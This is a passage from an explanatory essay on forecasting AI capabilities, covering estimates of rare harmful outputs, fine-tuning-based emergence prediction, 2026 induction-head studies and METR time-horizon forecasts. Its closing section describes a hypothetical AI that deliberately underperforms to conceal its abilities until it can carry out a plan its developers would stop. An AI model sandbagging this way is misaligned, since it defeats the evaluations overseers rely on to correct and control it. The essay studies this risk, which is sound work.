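where $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, and $b$ and $c$ are constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in the test. In an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The exponent has halved, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 reaches 10%, and one in 100,000 reaches about 32%. A behaviour that testers would probably never see can therefore become easy to produce for someone who finds the right query.

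Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts are useful as rough estimates of the risk, but a factor of ten is a wide margin.

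In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging whole answers. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. All the forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, but a determined attacker would adapt.

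The method also predicts what the same model will do when more people use it, not what its successor will be able to do. The models had been trained to refuse these requests, so a rare answer may come from a capability they already have but usually don't show.

#### Bringing the ability forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict abilities that current models don't show at all. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the point where performance starts to rise toward weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They described the pattern with

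$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from fitting the formula to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they put in the handful of examples that normally go into the prompt.

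They fitted this formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared the predictions with versions that had 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 units of loss of the true point. They then left out the best checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Training computation needed for the ability, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
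|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If developers quadrupled their training computation every year and nothing else changed, this would give about six months to a year of warning. Better training methods would shorten that time. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and solves almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a version with around 325 billion weights would start to solve them, but nobody can check this because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

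Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for tasks on which models already performed above chance, which extended to models trained with 1,000 times as much computation. A weak early version therefore helps forecasters once it is good enough to measure. Before that, fine-tuning can create an artificial early version, but it gives much less warning.

#### Tests in 2026

Two 2026 studies tried to predict when a model would learn to copy a list, a skill that depends on an induction head and another head that connects each token to the one before it.

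Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seed. The order in which the networks formed the connecting head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977). The head formed a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, about 15% of training. So even when the timing of an ability varies randomly between seeds, it may still be predictable within a single run.

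But the same sign can mislead. Howe built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and blocked the networks from acquiring the copying skill. The connecting head formed anyway, so the forecast based on it gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted a formula to five Pythia models and predicted when the same skill would form in six other models. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, and the median error was 5%. Five of the six other models were closely related to the original ones and were trained on a cleaned version of the same text.

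These forecasts are better than any published for hacking or research, but they're for a simple skill whose mechanism researchers already understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new prediction methods will make sudden abilities easier to predict, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are.

### What forecasters did with the signs

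Forecasters can also be wrong about a capability when they can already see its weak version. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task they could complete half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by year's end. Because progress might recently have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40.

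Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra's March revision may have been too large. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the best models have a time horizon of about 40 hours. That is well above her January median but less than half of her March guess. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks and the year isn't quite over.

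Cotra had several years of data and had noticed that progress might be accelerating, but she gave this too little weight. She didn't dismiss the models for still being poor at long tasks. Christiano called Codex "still not useful" in 2021 but expected it to improve steadily. In both cases, the weak version was a better guide to the direction of progress than to its speed. But Cotra and Christiano both follow AI closely, and people who try a poor early version once and lose interest may well dismiss the models too early.

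Cotra also describes how steady progress could lead to a sudden change. A one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is hard to split between several people, but a project that takes months can usually be divided into smaller pieces. Once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some of them might plan a project and give the pieces to others, and together they could take on projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months. But if it works for many projects, the horizon would have passed a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes, with nothing unusual in the trend beforehand.

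### When weakness has another cause

A model can also do badly because of how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. GPT-5 likewise became much better at long multiplication when it was allowed to reason. In such cases, a strong version of the ability can appear without a new model, as soon as somebody finds a better prompt or adds a tool. An evaluator who had tested only the old set-up would have mistaken the poor result for an early stage of the ability.

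Fine-tuning can help reveal such hidden abilities, and Snell and colleagues suspect this may be part of why their method works. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or just brings out what it can already do. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

A model that holds back on purpose would be harder to deal with. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to carry out a plan its developers would stop, so its best strategy would be to spend a year seeming less capable than it is. The weaker version that Christiano expects would exist, but nobody would notice it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason not to act at all. That reason would disappear once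 it could hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour.

Deliberate failure would undermine most of the methods above. If a model fails on purpose every time, more attempts only produce more failures, and extrapolating from them gives false reassurance. Fine-tuning on correct solutions might stop the deliberate failures, though Snell and colleagues didn't test that. Signs inside the network, such as the attention head in Howe's experiment, don't depend on the model performing well. But researchers have to know which mechanism to look for, and for abilities like hacking they don't.
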